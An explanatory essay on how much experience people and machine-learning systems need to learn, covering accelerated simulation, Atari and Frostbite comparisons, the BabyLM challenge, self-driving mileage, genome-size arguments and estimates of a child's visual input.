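# How Much Experience People and Machines Need to Learn, and What Accelerated Simulation Changes

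## What the comparisons measure

People and machine-learning systems both improve with practice, but they need very different amounts of it. A person can usually play an unfamiliar video game passably after a few hours. A program may need years of play to learn a similar game, but it can get them in hours because a computer can run many copies of the game at once, often each faster than real time. *PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025) describes an especially large run of 640 billion steps of an online role-playing game, completed in 3 days and 8 hours on six graphics cards. That is roughly 12,000 years of play, or about 150 years per hour.

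A person who spends a four-hour evening learning the game seems to learn about 26 million times faster than the program if we count its 12,000 years of simulated play, but only 20 times faster if we count the 80 hours the run took in real time. Neither ratio accounts for how well the person and the program play at the end.

### Four quantities

These comparisons tend to mix four quantities. Experience is what a learner takes in or does while learning, and people count it in hours, words, frames, games or miles. Sample efficiency, the term researchers use most, means how little experience a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance. Computation is the amount of arithmetic a machine performs. Run time is how long a training run takes by the clock. The fourth quantity is the time until a system is in everyday use, which includes time spent on building the simulator, failed training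 runs, testing, and any other work needed before people rely on the system.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2016) compares a professional gamer with the deep Q-network, a 2015 program that learned Atari games from screen pixels. For each game, the program had 200 million frames of experience, about 924 hours of play, while the gamer had about two hours of practice. The program also stored its frames and replayed each one about eight more times on average, which added computation but no new experience.

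The time a training run takes can also differ from the time needed to reach everyday use. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot in simulation to climb stairs and cross obstacles in under twenty minutes. Comparable earlier projects had taken 12 to 120 hours. The twenty minutes don't include the adjustments that fixed a dragging leg and odd body heights, or the trials on the physical robot, whose imperfect map of the ground led the team to cap its commanded speed at 0.6 metres per second. Short runs help because developers have to repeat training many times to find settings that work, but the length of the last successful run is a poor guide to how long the whole project took.

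### Some terms

Programs that play games or control robots mostly learn by reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* describes as learning by trial and error, with rewards that make a behaviour more likely to recur. GT Sophy, a program that races cars in the video game Gran Turismo, began with no information about what its controls did. It learned by trying them that the accelerator moves the car, and it received a small reward for going forward, one of its developers told Michigan Public (2022).

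Such a program learns a policy, which is the rule it uses to choose its next action. The walking robot's policy takes in the joint positions, the body's speed and the height of the nearby ground, and outputs a target position for each joint fifty times a second.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, such as a simulated robot walking until it falls over or twenty seconds pass. NVIDIA's glossary *Key Terminology* also uses the word for the ordered record of states, actions and rewards from the attempt.

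Language models start with pretraining, which is broad training, usually on text or video, before any training for particular tasks. A model that will later write software may first practise predicting the next word in text from a large part of the internet. Developers count that text in tokens, the units in which a model reads it. A token is somewhat shorter than a word on average. For example, a model might read "cat" as one token and "unfamiliarity" as three.

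### How simulated years add up

The headline figures for simulated practice come from a short formula:

simulated experience = number of copies × speed of each copy relative to real time × run time

Suppose that 4,096 copies of a task run at three times real speed for two hours. Together they produce 4,096 × 3 × 2 = 24,576 hours of simulated experience, or about 2.8 years. Dividing by the run time gives the speed-up factor, which is 12,288 hours of simulated experience per hour on the clock. But each copy covers only six hours of the task. A single copy at the same speed would need more than eleven months to reach the same total, and many short stretches of practice are not always as useful as one long one.

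In the walking robot's training, for example, simulated robots gathered experience under a fixed policy, then the program used that experience to update the policy, and the cycle repeated. Rudin and colleagues ran 4,096 robots through 1,500 updates, with each robot taking 24 time steps between updates, at 50 steps per simulated second. That is about 147 million steps, or 819 hours of walking, of which each robot contributed twelve minutes. If the run took close to the full twenty minutes, each robot ran at only about 0.6 times real speed, including the pauses for updating. The speed-up of nearly 2,500 times came entirely from the number of robots.

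A speed-up factor alone does not show how much uninterrupted practice each robot had. According to NVIDIA, one second of simulation for a humanoid robot on rough terrain equals about 27 minutes of real experience, a factor of 1,620. Simulating 1,620 robots at real speed would give the same factor as simulating 162 robots at ten times real speed, but each robot in the second group would get ten times as much uninterrupted practice.

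The ratio of simulated time to real time also varies a great deal between projects. ScienceAlert reports that GT Sophy accumulated more than 45,000 driving hours during nine or more days of further training, or roughly 200 hours of driving per real hour. The same calculation for the role-playing game gives about 1.3 million.

### What a fair comparison has to fix

A ratio between human and machine experience means little without a defined task, level of performance, unit of experience, and starting point for counting.

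Giving people and machines the same task is difficult. *Can We Distinguish Machine Learning from Human Learning?* (2019) calls for posing the problem to both in a sufficiently comparable way, and warns that the order of the training examples can speed up or slow down either kind of learner. People also differ from one another, so a study may need hundreds of participants. Controlling the learning conditions closely can change the result. Several earlier studies of image recognition had found that people learned more efficiently than neural networks. *Comparing supervised learning dynamics* (2024) tested both side by side under closely controlled conditions and found that the networks matched human data efficiency but were worse at generalising what they had learned to new cases.

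The level of performance matters because the last stretch of improvement can take far longer than everything before it. GT Sophy needed about an hour to get round a track and about four hours to drive as well as the average player. Reaching the top 1% took one to two days, and racing evenly with the very best took another ten, its developer told Michigan Public. The run time for "learning to race" can therefore be four hours or nearly twelve days, a roughly seventyfold difference for the same program and game.

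Commonly used ratios often compare amounts of experience without checking that they led to equal skill. Lake and colleagues point out that the deep Q-network had almost 500 times as much experience as the human gamer, but performed at less than 10% of the human level on Frostbite, a game of hopping across ice floes to build an igloo. The 500-to-one ratio therefore doesn't measure how much more experience the network needs to match a human at that game. A milestone in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, is better specified because it sets the games, the skill level and the amount of experience. It requires a system to beat novices at half of the Atari games after twenty minutes of play.

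The choice of unit can change a ratio by orders of magnitude. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person who hears and sees 2,000 words an hour has taken in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, and that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. At 100 trillion, the ratio is 500,000 to one. Patel also puts everything a person sees, hears and otherwise senses at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. If the total is 100 billion, the ratio drops to 1,000 to one. He prefers the narrower count, which includes only words.

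Tasks are also easy to confuse with attempts. A student may do a textbook problem once or twice, but a common method of training language models generates hundreds to thousands of attempts at each problem, so counting problems greatly understates how much practice the model gets.

Even "years of play" depends on how much game time each step represents. Suarez's figures work out to about 0.6 seconds for each of the 640 billion steps. If each step represented a fiftieth of a second, as it does for the walking robot, the same number of steps would come to about 400 years instead of 12,000.

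The measured amount of experience a learner needs depends on when counting starts. Suppose Ana, who is twenty, reaches a certain lap time in a new racing game after 10 hours, having already spent 990 hours on other games. A program reaches the same lap time after 10,000 simulated hours, having been pretrained on 100,000 hours of video of people playing. At sixteen waking hours a day, Ana has been awake for 116,800 hours in her life.

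| Counting starts at | Ana's hours | Program's hours | Program to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact with this game, for both | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 to 1 |
| Ana's first video game; the program's first contact with this one | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 to 1 |
| Ana's birth; the program's first contact with this game | 116,800 | 10,000 | about 1 to 12 |
| Ana's birth; the start of the program's pretraining | 116,800 | 110,000 | about 1 to 1 |

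Every row describes the same two learners, yet someone could use the top row to argue that people are better learners or the third row to argue that machines are. The third row counts Ana's childhood but leaves out the program's earlier training.

Counting a person's earlier experience does not always close the gap, however. Patel observes that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Adding the waking hours from some 16 years of earlier physical experience multiplies that figure by more than 4,000. Even with those years included, he estimates that the total is at least three to four orders of magnitude below what Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving models. He does not give the companies' totals in hours, so the size of the remaining gap is hard to check.

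Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that a test of intelligence must control for experience and for priors, meaning what a learner already knows or assumes, because developers can reach almost any level of skill by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or enough data. He would have people and machines start with similar basic knowledge about such things as objects and numbers. But he would make no allowance for the inborn human strategies for learning, since those are what he wants to measure. Someone who regards these strategies as the product of a long evolutionary training may well find that unfair to the machine.

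### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing had already considered education alongside evolution in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he looked for a way to program a computer that could pass for a person in written conversation. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that at this rate sixty people might need fifty years to write the whole program by hand. He suggested instead writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it.

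Nobody could expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this search to evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

Turing hoped that the experimenter would be quicker than evolution, for two reasons. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed it up. The experimenter also does not depend on random mutations. If he can trace a weakness to its cause, he can probably think of a change that would correct it.

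Turing expected to save time in the search for a good learner. He assumed, as a first approximation, that educating it would take about as much work as educating a human child. He knew that electronic parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, but he treated the difference as a margin of safety to cover losses of speed elsewhere, and did not suggest that it would speed up the machine's education. He also wanted to give the machine instructions in some language, because the amount of information that reaches a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given.

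### Four views

There are four current views on how people and machines compare as learners. The first is that people learn more from each hour or word, and that giving machines more data hides this difference without removing it. The second is that people bring earlier learning to a task, which the usual ratios undercount by leaving out childhood, evolution or both. The third is that a machine can make up for learning inefficiently if a computer can supply simulated practice quickly and cheaply. The fourth is that progress depends less on training speed than on the slow work of gathering real data and showing that a system works among real objects, roads and people.

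A person can hold more than one of these views. Patel, for instance, thinks that people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than current models, but that wasteful training can still be very profitable because developers spread its cost over billions of sessions.

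## The view that people learn better from less

Supporters of this view think people need less experience than machines because of the way people learn. To show this, they need an example in which a person reaches a similar level to a machine with far less experience, and some reason to think that the person's earlier life doesn't explain the result. None of the well-known examples fully meets both conditions.

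### Frostbite

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* made the Atari game Frostbite the standard example. After 924 hours of play, the deep Q-network still scored far below the professional gamer. The paper also discusses improved versions of the program. One that replayed its stored frames more selectively reached 83% of the professional's score, and another reached 96%. But the 83% version learned slowly. It scored below 3.5% after two hours (random play would have earned about 1.5%), only 19% after 116 hours, and 46% after 231.

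Two of the paper's authors, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, then tried the game themselves after watching about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. After roughly five minutes of play, Ullman scored 3,520 points and Tenenbaum 4,060, against the professional's average of 4,335. Both passed the professional within 20 minutes. Ullman's five-minute score is 81% of the professional's, close to where the improved program finished. If that program used the full 924 hours, it needed about 11,000 times as much play as he did. The usual 500-to-one ratio is smaller because it doesn't match the level of performance. But this result is informal. It comes from single sessions by two researchers with a stake in the answer, and the video gave them help that the program never had.

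Lake and colleagues suggest that people do so well because they quickly work out what kinds of object are on the screen, how these affect one another and what the game is about, and use this rough causal model to plan. Novices may guess wrongly that the fish are dangerous and still play better than chance within minutes. The deep Q-network learns which action tends to lead to more points from a given screen, without building such a model. It relies on the points that Frostbite awards for each ice floe. Without those points, it would have to act at random until it happened to complete an igloo.

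A causal model also lets a player change goals. Someone who knows Frostbite can aim for the lowest possible score, or try to beat a friend by only a few points, with little or no retraining. Lake and colleagues expected the network to fail badly if the goal changed, or even if the objects changed colour.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports tests of this kind. In a Frostbite variant labelled easy, the researchers moved the ice floes, and agents that had scored about 300 scored between 4 and 11. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, turning all the cars black lowered the agents' scores by ten points at most, so colour mattered less than Lake and colleagues had feared. Stopping all the cars, which would make the road easier for a person to cross, cut scores from above 30 to 7 or less.

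This rigidity is now better evidence for the view than the slow learning curves are. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program that plans with a learned model of each game, beat the human reference score on the median game of a standard Atari test after about two hours of play. Programs like it still do badly on some games that require long exploration before any reward. But the need for hundreds of hours of play was specific to one family of programs, the deep Q-network and its successors.

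Lake and colleagues give a second example, which involves even less experience. People who see one instance of a new handwritten character can recognise it in other people's writing, draw new versions, and break it into strokes. The standard collection for training programs to read digits has 6,000 images of each digit, and although the best networks come very close to human accuracy on it, they only learn to tell the digits apart. The same researchers had built a program that represents characters as sequences of pen strokes. They report that it made progress towards learning new characters as people do, but did not fully match them. This suggests, as this view predicts, that the learner's design matters as well as the quantity of data.

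A reviewer of the paper objected that a person comes to Frostbite after years of related problems while the network starts from nothing, so the two are solving different tasks. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that this restated their own point. They argued that people never start from scratch, and that a machine that learns as people do would also have to bring rich knowledge to each new task. This is sensible advice for engineers, but it is also a large concession, because if people owe their speed to what they already know, the Frostbite comparison cannot show that they would learn faster from an equal start.

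### Words heard and words read

The largest ratio comes from language. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel calls the gap between a person's 200 million tokens and a leading model's tens to hundreds of trillions "close to a million fold". The human side is easy to rebuild:

2,000 words an hour × 16 waking hours × 365 days × 18 years ≈ 210 million words

Patel treats words and tokens as equal. At a typical four tokens to three words, 210 million words would be about 280 million tokens, which lowers the ratio by a little over a quarter. The range in the number of training tokens matters much more. With his figure of 200 million for a person, ten trillion training tokens give a ratio of 50,000 to one, and the ratio reaches a million to one only at 200 trillion. So "close to a million fold" fits the upper part of his range, and 50,000 to a few million would be a fairer summary.

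His hourly rate looks reasonable for a child who grows up surrounded by talk. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) puts a child's total exposure at about 50 million words by age five, when several studies find that children process syntax much as adults do. That is about 27,000 words a day, or 2,100 an hour if the child is awake for 13 hours.

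Recordings show that the rate varies widely between homes. Researchers in the Denver area gave 329 families children's clothes with a recorder in the pocket, and used software to count the adult words spoken within about ten feet. In a 70-hour check, the software's counts were on average 2% below those of human transcribers. Across 3,213 twelve-hour recordings, the number of adult words did not depend on the child's age after early infancy, which supports using one flat rate for the early years. Children in poorer families heard fewer words on average. An earlier projection, from monthly one-hour visits to 42 homes, put the gap between poorer and richer families at 30 million words by age four. Over 14-hour days, that is nearly 1,500 words an hour, or three-quarters of Patel's rate.

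If a child hears a quarter as many words as Patel assumes, the ratio would be four times as large. Uncertainty about training totals can change it by a factor of ten or more, so better counts of children's words would not make the ratio much more certain.

A more basic problem is that the ratio compares how much each learner took in rather than how much each needed. A leading model also learns many languages, programming, and a good deal of law and medicine, so the totals do not measure how many tokens a model would need to match one eighteen-year-old's English.

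### What a model can learn from 100 million words

In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, researchers compete to train the best language model they can on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The larger limit is about half the number of words Patel estimates a person encounters by adulthood, and about ten years' worth at the rate Bazin and colleagues use for young children.

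The most common test is BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing earns 50%. Individual people choose the expected sentence nearly 90% of the time, and their pooled answers are right 96% of the time. The highest-scoring model that Bazin and colleagues found is GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which reached 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million.

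A model trained on about as many words as a child encounters thus scores within a few points of an individual adult on ordinary grammar. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, found that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's much larger language model. These results make it hard to treat the million-fold ratio as a measure of how much more language a machine needs to learn grammar.

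The models have some help that children lack, because a model may read its 100 million words ten times. The organisers introduced this limit of one billion words in total in 2025, partly because extra passes had improved scores the year before and partly because dozens of repetitions do not resemble a child's experience. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the same limits for this year's competition. A billion words is still twenty times what a child hears by age five. The organisers of earlier editions defended repetition by arguing that people can go back to their memories of what they have heard, but Bazin and colleagues find no justification for equating this with rereading the data.

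The choice of text can also help. A third of GPT-BERT's training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection that a larger language model wrote, so GPT-BERT may have learned indirectly from some of that model's much larger training data. Only about a tenth of GPT-BERT's training text was speech to children.

GPT-BERT's 86% also dates from before the limit on repetition, and later competitors have struggled to improve on it. In 2025 no entry in the 100-million-word track beat the organisers' baselines, which included new versions of GPT-BERT trained under the limit. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth edition in February, with Dutch and Chinese alongside English. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the new edition's leaderboard was 80.75% on 6 May, though that was early in the competition.

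Models do much worse on the constructions that linguists care about most. To turn "The boy who is smiling is tall" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. A learner who always moved the first "is" would produce "Is the boy who smiling is tall?" Children rarely hear sentences that would rule this out, yet they learn to form such questions correctly, which some linguists take as evidence of inborn grammatical knowledge. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on under 100 million words score hardly above chance on forming questions, whatever the size and content of the training text. The models failed in similar ways after 10 million words and after 50 million.

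The gap is wider outside grammar. Charpentier and colleagues found that entries fell short of people on GLUE, a set of tests of skills such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. On a test of everyday knowledge, where guessing would score 50%, entries stayed below 60%. One of the prize-winning papers tested whether models can detect when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for example by saying too little or something irrelevant. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

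The organisers had also hoped to test models by putting a task in the input, with no further training, but gave up because in-context learning did not emerge reliably from so little data. Earlier work had found that the internal mechanisms it requires develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. This failure is probably the BabyLM programme's best evidence that people learn better from less. A ten-year-old who has heard 100 million words can learn the rules of a card game from an explanation and start playing, while models trained on the same number of words still cannot reliably learn from what someone has just told them.

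Researchers disagree about how human-like the learning is. Wilcox (2025), one of the challenge's organisers, concludes that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-scale dataset, though not yet by mechanisms that are plausible for people. Bazin and colleagues emphasise that a small model scored the same on BLiMP after 4.3 million words of conversation with children as after 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. They argue that more childlike input should make some difference if the model learned as children do, and infer that it learns differently. However, BLiMP may test too little of what children get from conversation for the difference to appear.

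### Hours on the road

Patel estimates a gap of at least three to four orders of magnitude for driving, even counting a teenager's earlier life. This estimate needs a similar check. He gives no totals, but fleet mileage can serve as a rough substitute. A teenager who has been awake 16 hours a day for 16 years has 93,440 hours of experience, and 20 hours of driving practice add little to that.

In September, Waymo (2026) reported a total of 270 million autonomous miles. Tesla can also collect recordings from its customers' cars. The table uses ten billion miles as an illustrative figure for a fleet of that kind and converts both distances to hours at an average of 30 miles an hour.

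| Miles driven | Hours | Ratio to 20 hours of practice | Ratio to 16 waking years plus practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million (Waymo) | 9 million | 450,000 to 1 | about 96 to 1 |
| 10 billion (illustrative) | 333 million | about 17 million to 1 | about 3,600 to 1 |

Ten billion miles would support Patel's claim, giving a ratio of about three and a half orders of magnitude, whereas Waymo's mileage gives only two. City taxis may well average less than 30 miles an hour, but even at 15 miles an hour, the Waymo ratio would rise only to about 190.

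However, Waymo's software may have trained on far more or far less driving than this mileage suggests. The software could already drive when it covered most of that distance, and a competent driver learns little from ordinary traffic, so engineers may keep only a small share of the recordings for training. But the total leaves out simulated driving and any miles driven with a person in control.

The drivers also reach different levels of skill, since a teenager with 20 hours of practice is still a beginner. Waymo (2026) reported in June that, across 220 million miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes involving any reported injury than human drivers in the same areas. This is the company's own analysis, but if it is even roughly right, the average person does not drive that safely even after decades of practice. Waymo says the same distance equals more than 250 human lifetimes of driving, or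 at most 880,000 miles per lifetime. A fair ratio would count the software's driving only up to the point where it first drove as well as a new driver, and fleet totals do not show when that was.

Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay gives another example that avoids some of these problems. A person can learn within hours to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely. Companies have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, but their programs still cannot do complex, open-ended work. The person is also limited to the robot's body, so clumsy hardware cannot fully explain why the programs fail. A lifetime of handling objects might still explain much of the person's success.

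### Adding a skill to a trained model

Earlier learning could explain why people need less experience to learn something new, so the strongest arguments that people learn better compare them with machines that have also been trained beforehand. Patel argues that models still need a lot of data to learn new skills after pretraining. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that the trillions of tokens in pretraining only make up for the evolution that a machine never had. A pretrained model should then be in something like the position of an educated adult, and should need little data to learn further skills.

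By his account, AI companies need at least hundreds of experts for each skill. The experts write example answers and marking criteria, and explain their reasoning. One group might convert old documents into polished Word files, while another drafts securities filings. The model then practises by reinforcement learning, making many attempts at each task, which a checker marks. The experts' examples matter because reinforcement learning cannot start unless the model already has some chance of producing a correct answer. By contrast, a person who can already program does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

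If a course has 1,000 exercises, a student who does each one twice makes 2,000 attempts. A model that tries each one 500 times makes 500,000, or 250 times as many. Patel adds that the model also works through far more tasks than a student does. The 250-fold ratio is much smaller than a million, but it is harder to explain away because both learners start with a broad education.

Models may need so many attempts partly because of how they are taught. A checker that only marks an attempt right or wrong gives at most one bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt is. This limit led Turing to want instructions in language for his child machine. A student who gets an exercise wrong can read the worked solution and see which step failed. If a model could use a written correction equally well, it might need far fewer attempts.

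Patel's evidence also concerns what companies buy, which may be more than a model needs. He points to job advertisements and to an industry that earns billions of dollars a year from expert data. A company that wants a model to handle a million customers' documents has good reason to pay for many unusual cases, and a hundred experts who each contribute a few examples provide less teaching than a hundred teachers would. Models can also learn some things quickly. For example, a leading model can often use an unfamiliar software library after reading its documentation once. Patel's argument is stronger for skills that a model must perform reliably and retain between sessions, because what it learns in context does not change its parameters.

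Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in the last few years, and thinks that companies have mainly broadened and improved the data. He cites an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by only four months. Competitors can collect a leading model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but they cannot extract the details of its design or training methods that way. He reasons that catching up would take longer if those details were responsible for most of the progress. The inference is plausible but indirect, because published research and staff who change employers also spread methods.

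### Eighteen years of experience, then thirty hours

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, imagines giving a general learning algorithm the equivalent of an 18-year childhood in varied virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, followed by 30 hours in real cars with minimal instruction. He says no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a human. If one could, he argues, somebody would already have used it, because the method would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have had to do.

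The challenge requires learning from many different activities to carry over to a new one, as a teenager's does. The amount of experience is not the obstacle. Eighteen years at 16 waking hours a day is about 105,000 hours, while Suarez's role-playing run covered some 12,000 years of play in just over three days.

The writer Byrnes was arguing with agreed that some ideas are still missing, especially for models of the world that transfer to new situations and keep learning. But he gave a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. The program would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's present in-car computer. He thought this was a major reason companies had not taken this approach, so their not taking it was weaker evidence about the algorithms than Byrnes supposed.

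Two years of driving round the clock is 17,520 hours, or about a sixth of the waking hours in an 18-year-old's life. A machine that learned to drive this way would have needed less total experience than a person, but nearly 600 times as much driving as the 30 hours Byrnes allows. The reply therefore gives some reason to hope that machines can learn one task, but it doesn't answer his question about general experience. The memory limit need not prevent a test, since researchers could run the program in a data centre and have it drive in a realistic simulator it had never used before.

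## The view that people bring earlier learning

Samuel Knoche, the writer who answered Byrnes on driving, thinks most of the gap between people and machines comes from unfair comparisons. In *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, he points out that the usual ratios compare a person with a network whose parameters start at random. Evolution and years of seeing, moving and talking have already shaped the person, while the network has to learn what an object is while it learns the game. By this account, a teenager who spends thirty hours learning to drive is adding to nearly two decades of earlier training.

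Knoche agrees that people learn new tasks from little experience, but he credits their priors more than their way of learning. Suppose, for example, that a player has to find out which of a million equally likely rules governs a game, and each observation eliminates half of the remaining rules. A beginner needs about 20 observations, but a player who has learned from earlier games to consider only eight of those rules needs three. Someone who counts only the new observations will conclude that the experienced player learns nearly seven times as fast, although both players eliminate rules at the same rate.

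Her prior helps only if the right rule is among the eight. This is why people learn a game much more slowly when researchers redraw its ladders and monsters to be unrecognizable. No learner can be quick at everything, because a prior that suits one kind of world will mislead in another.

Similar reasoning applies to a child who sees one dog and then recognises others. As *The Trap of the Three Buckets* (2026) points out, she has already spent years learning that objects persist, how animals move, what faces look like, and that adults point at things and name them. She attaches the word "dog" to a category she had almost formed.

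Some of what people bring to a task comes from childhood and some from evolution. Knoche warns that "evolution" is not an explanation unless one specifies what it passed on. The size of the genome limits what that could be.

### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each has one of four forms and takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome takes about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Patel gives 3 gigabytes, probably because he counts one byte per pair. Only 1–2% of the genome codes for proteins, although some of the rest controls when and where genes are active.

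Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares the genome's capacity with the size of the brain's wiring diagram. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with at least a thousand connections, and picking one target out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections × 37 bits ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 460 terabytes, or roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. By contrast, the worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so a complete list of targets would fit in about 8 kilobytes, and the wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next. The human genome cannot list every connection in the human brain, so Zador concludes that it must hold rules for growing them. A short rule can wire a very large network. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. Parts of the brain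 may be wired in a similar way, since many neuroscientists suspect that the neocortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit.

Zador thinks that animals owe most of their early competence to these rules rather than to a powerful learning method that engineers have yet to discover. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and a spider is born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

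He also explains why evolution would favour inherited ability. If two species end up equally capable, but one has 98% of its adult ability at birth while the other starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive that month and its generations are shorter. Learning is useful when the details change too quickly to be inherited. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

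People fit this argument less well than colts do. Zador calls them an outlier because they spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. He points out that infants can tell faces apart soon after birth and that a particular brain area handles faces, though each person has to learn which faces belong to whom. He suggests that inherited circuits may similarly speed up language learning. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how much a teenager's driving depends on inherited wiring.

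Zador describes evolution as a slow outer loop of learning around the faster loop of a single life. Evolution has drawn on the lives of quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years, and he argues that a network's training should count as the equivalent of both loops together. If so, a fair ratio would include evolution on the human side. But animals pass on genes that have survived selection, not their experience, and the human genome can hold no more than 750 megabytes of information. At four characters a token, that much plain text would be about 190 million tokens, roughly as many as Patel thinks a person hears and reads by adulthood.

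### Patel's objection

In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel uses the genome's size to argue against treating evolution as the human equivalent of pretraining. He estimates that leading models have roughly five trillion parameters, which at two bytes each would fill 10 terabytes, about 13,000 times the genome's capacity. A newborn therefore cannot inherit anything like a trained model's parameters, so a person has to learn the equivalent within one lifetime.

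Zador also starts from how little the genome can hold, but he draws a different conclusion because he thinks this limit may be useful. Evolution cannot pass on a list of particular answers, so it has to favour general wiring rules, which are more likely to work in new situations. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) applies this idea to artificial networks by generating a network's connections from a much smaller description. Its results suggest that this compression pushes a network towards simple circuits that it can reuse and adapt.

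The size of a prior is also a poor guide to its value. In the example of the million rules, only 17 bits of information are needed to narrow the choice to eight, which cuts the number of observations from 20 to three. A genome has room for a great many such shortcuts. So Patel's objection rules out an inherited store of adult knowledge but still allows a large head start.

Another difficulty is that a child starts with more than a genome. *The Trap of the Three Buckets* compares the genome to a seed, which contains a process that can produce a tree, given soil, water and light, rather than a miniature tree. A brain's growth likewise depends on chemistry, a womb, a body and other people. The 750 megabytes limit what the genes can specify, but not everything that shapes a growing brain.

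### Rewards and learning rules

Patel thinks evolution probably found good settings for learning rather than the content. In machine-learning terms, these would be hyperparameters, such as how far each experience should change the network, and loss functions, which define what counts as an error. Adam Marblestone, a guest on his podcast, argued that the loss functions were more important. In people, they would include hunger, pain, social approval and curiosity. This answer fits the genome's limits well, because a reward can be specified briefly and still affect everything an animal learns.

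Knoche finds the best evidence for it in Atari games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where points are so rare that a program acting at random almost never earns any. Programs that were also rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations did far better, and one of them, Agent57, beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the collection. But that result measures how well Agent57 eventually played, not how much play it needed to get there.

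Rewards may also explain less than they seem to. A child who touches a hot stove learns from the pain that stoves matter. But she may also work out that heat causes burns, and then avoid candles, irons and steam without touching them. That wider lesson depends on her understanding of cause and effect. Byrnes is also doubtful. According to Knoche, he expects the missing piece to be an undiscovered learning method in which the learner plans with a model of the world.

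Evolution might instead have found a better rule for changing the connections. Networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. The brain almost certainly does something else, because backpropagation needs precise, synchronized signals to travel backwards through the whole network. Researchers have designed several rules that brain cells could plausibly follow, but on current evidence none matches backpropagation on large models. Knoche therefore doubts that the brain's rule would help much on a graphics card, where the constraints of living cells don't apply. These results are weak evidence, because the brain's actual rule is unknown and may work better than the ones researchers have designed.

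### How much a child sees

The case for counting childhood usually starts with sight. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has already taken in far more data through the eyes than a language model reads. He counted two million fibres in the optic nerves, each carrying 10 bytes a second, over 16,000 waking hours:

2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes × 57.6 million seconds ≈ 1.15 petabytes

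A petabyte is a thousand terabytes. Ten trillion tokens at two bytes each come to 20 terabytes, so the child's total is about 57 times as large.

The first and largest of Knoche's three corrections is to how much data each fibre carries. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) recorded the signals guinea-pig retinas produced in response to movement in natural scenes. Live Science reported their calculation that the 100,000 ganglion cells in a guinea pig's retina, whose fibres make up the optic nerve, send about 875,000 bits a second. A human retina has about ten times as many cells, so it should send roughly 10 million bits a second, or 10 bits a second per fibre. LeCun had assumed 10 bytes, eight times as much.

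The second correction counts both eyes together as 1.2 times one eye, because what they see overlaps. The third updates the amount of text to 40 trillion tokens, the largest figure Knoche found for an openly available model.

| | LeCun, to age 4 | LeCun's assumptions, to age 12 | Knoche, to age 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibres, after any allowance for overlap | 2 million | 2 million | 1.2 million |
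| Bits per second per fibre | 80 | 80 | 10 |
| Waking seconds | 58 million | 173 million | 200 million |
| Visual data | 1.15 petabytes | 3.45 petabytes | 300 terabytes |
| Text for comparison | 20 terabytes | 20 terabytes | 80 terabytes |
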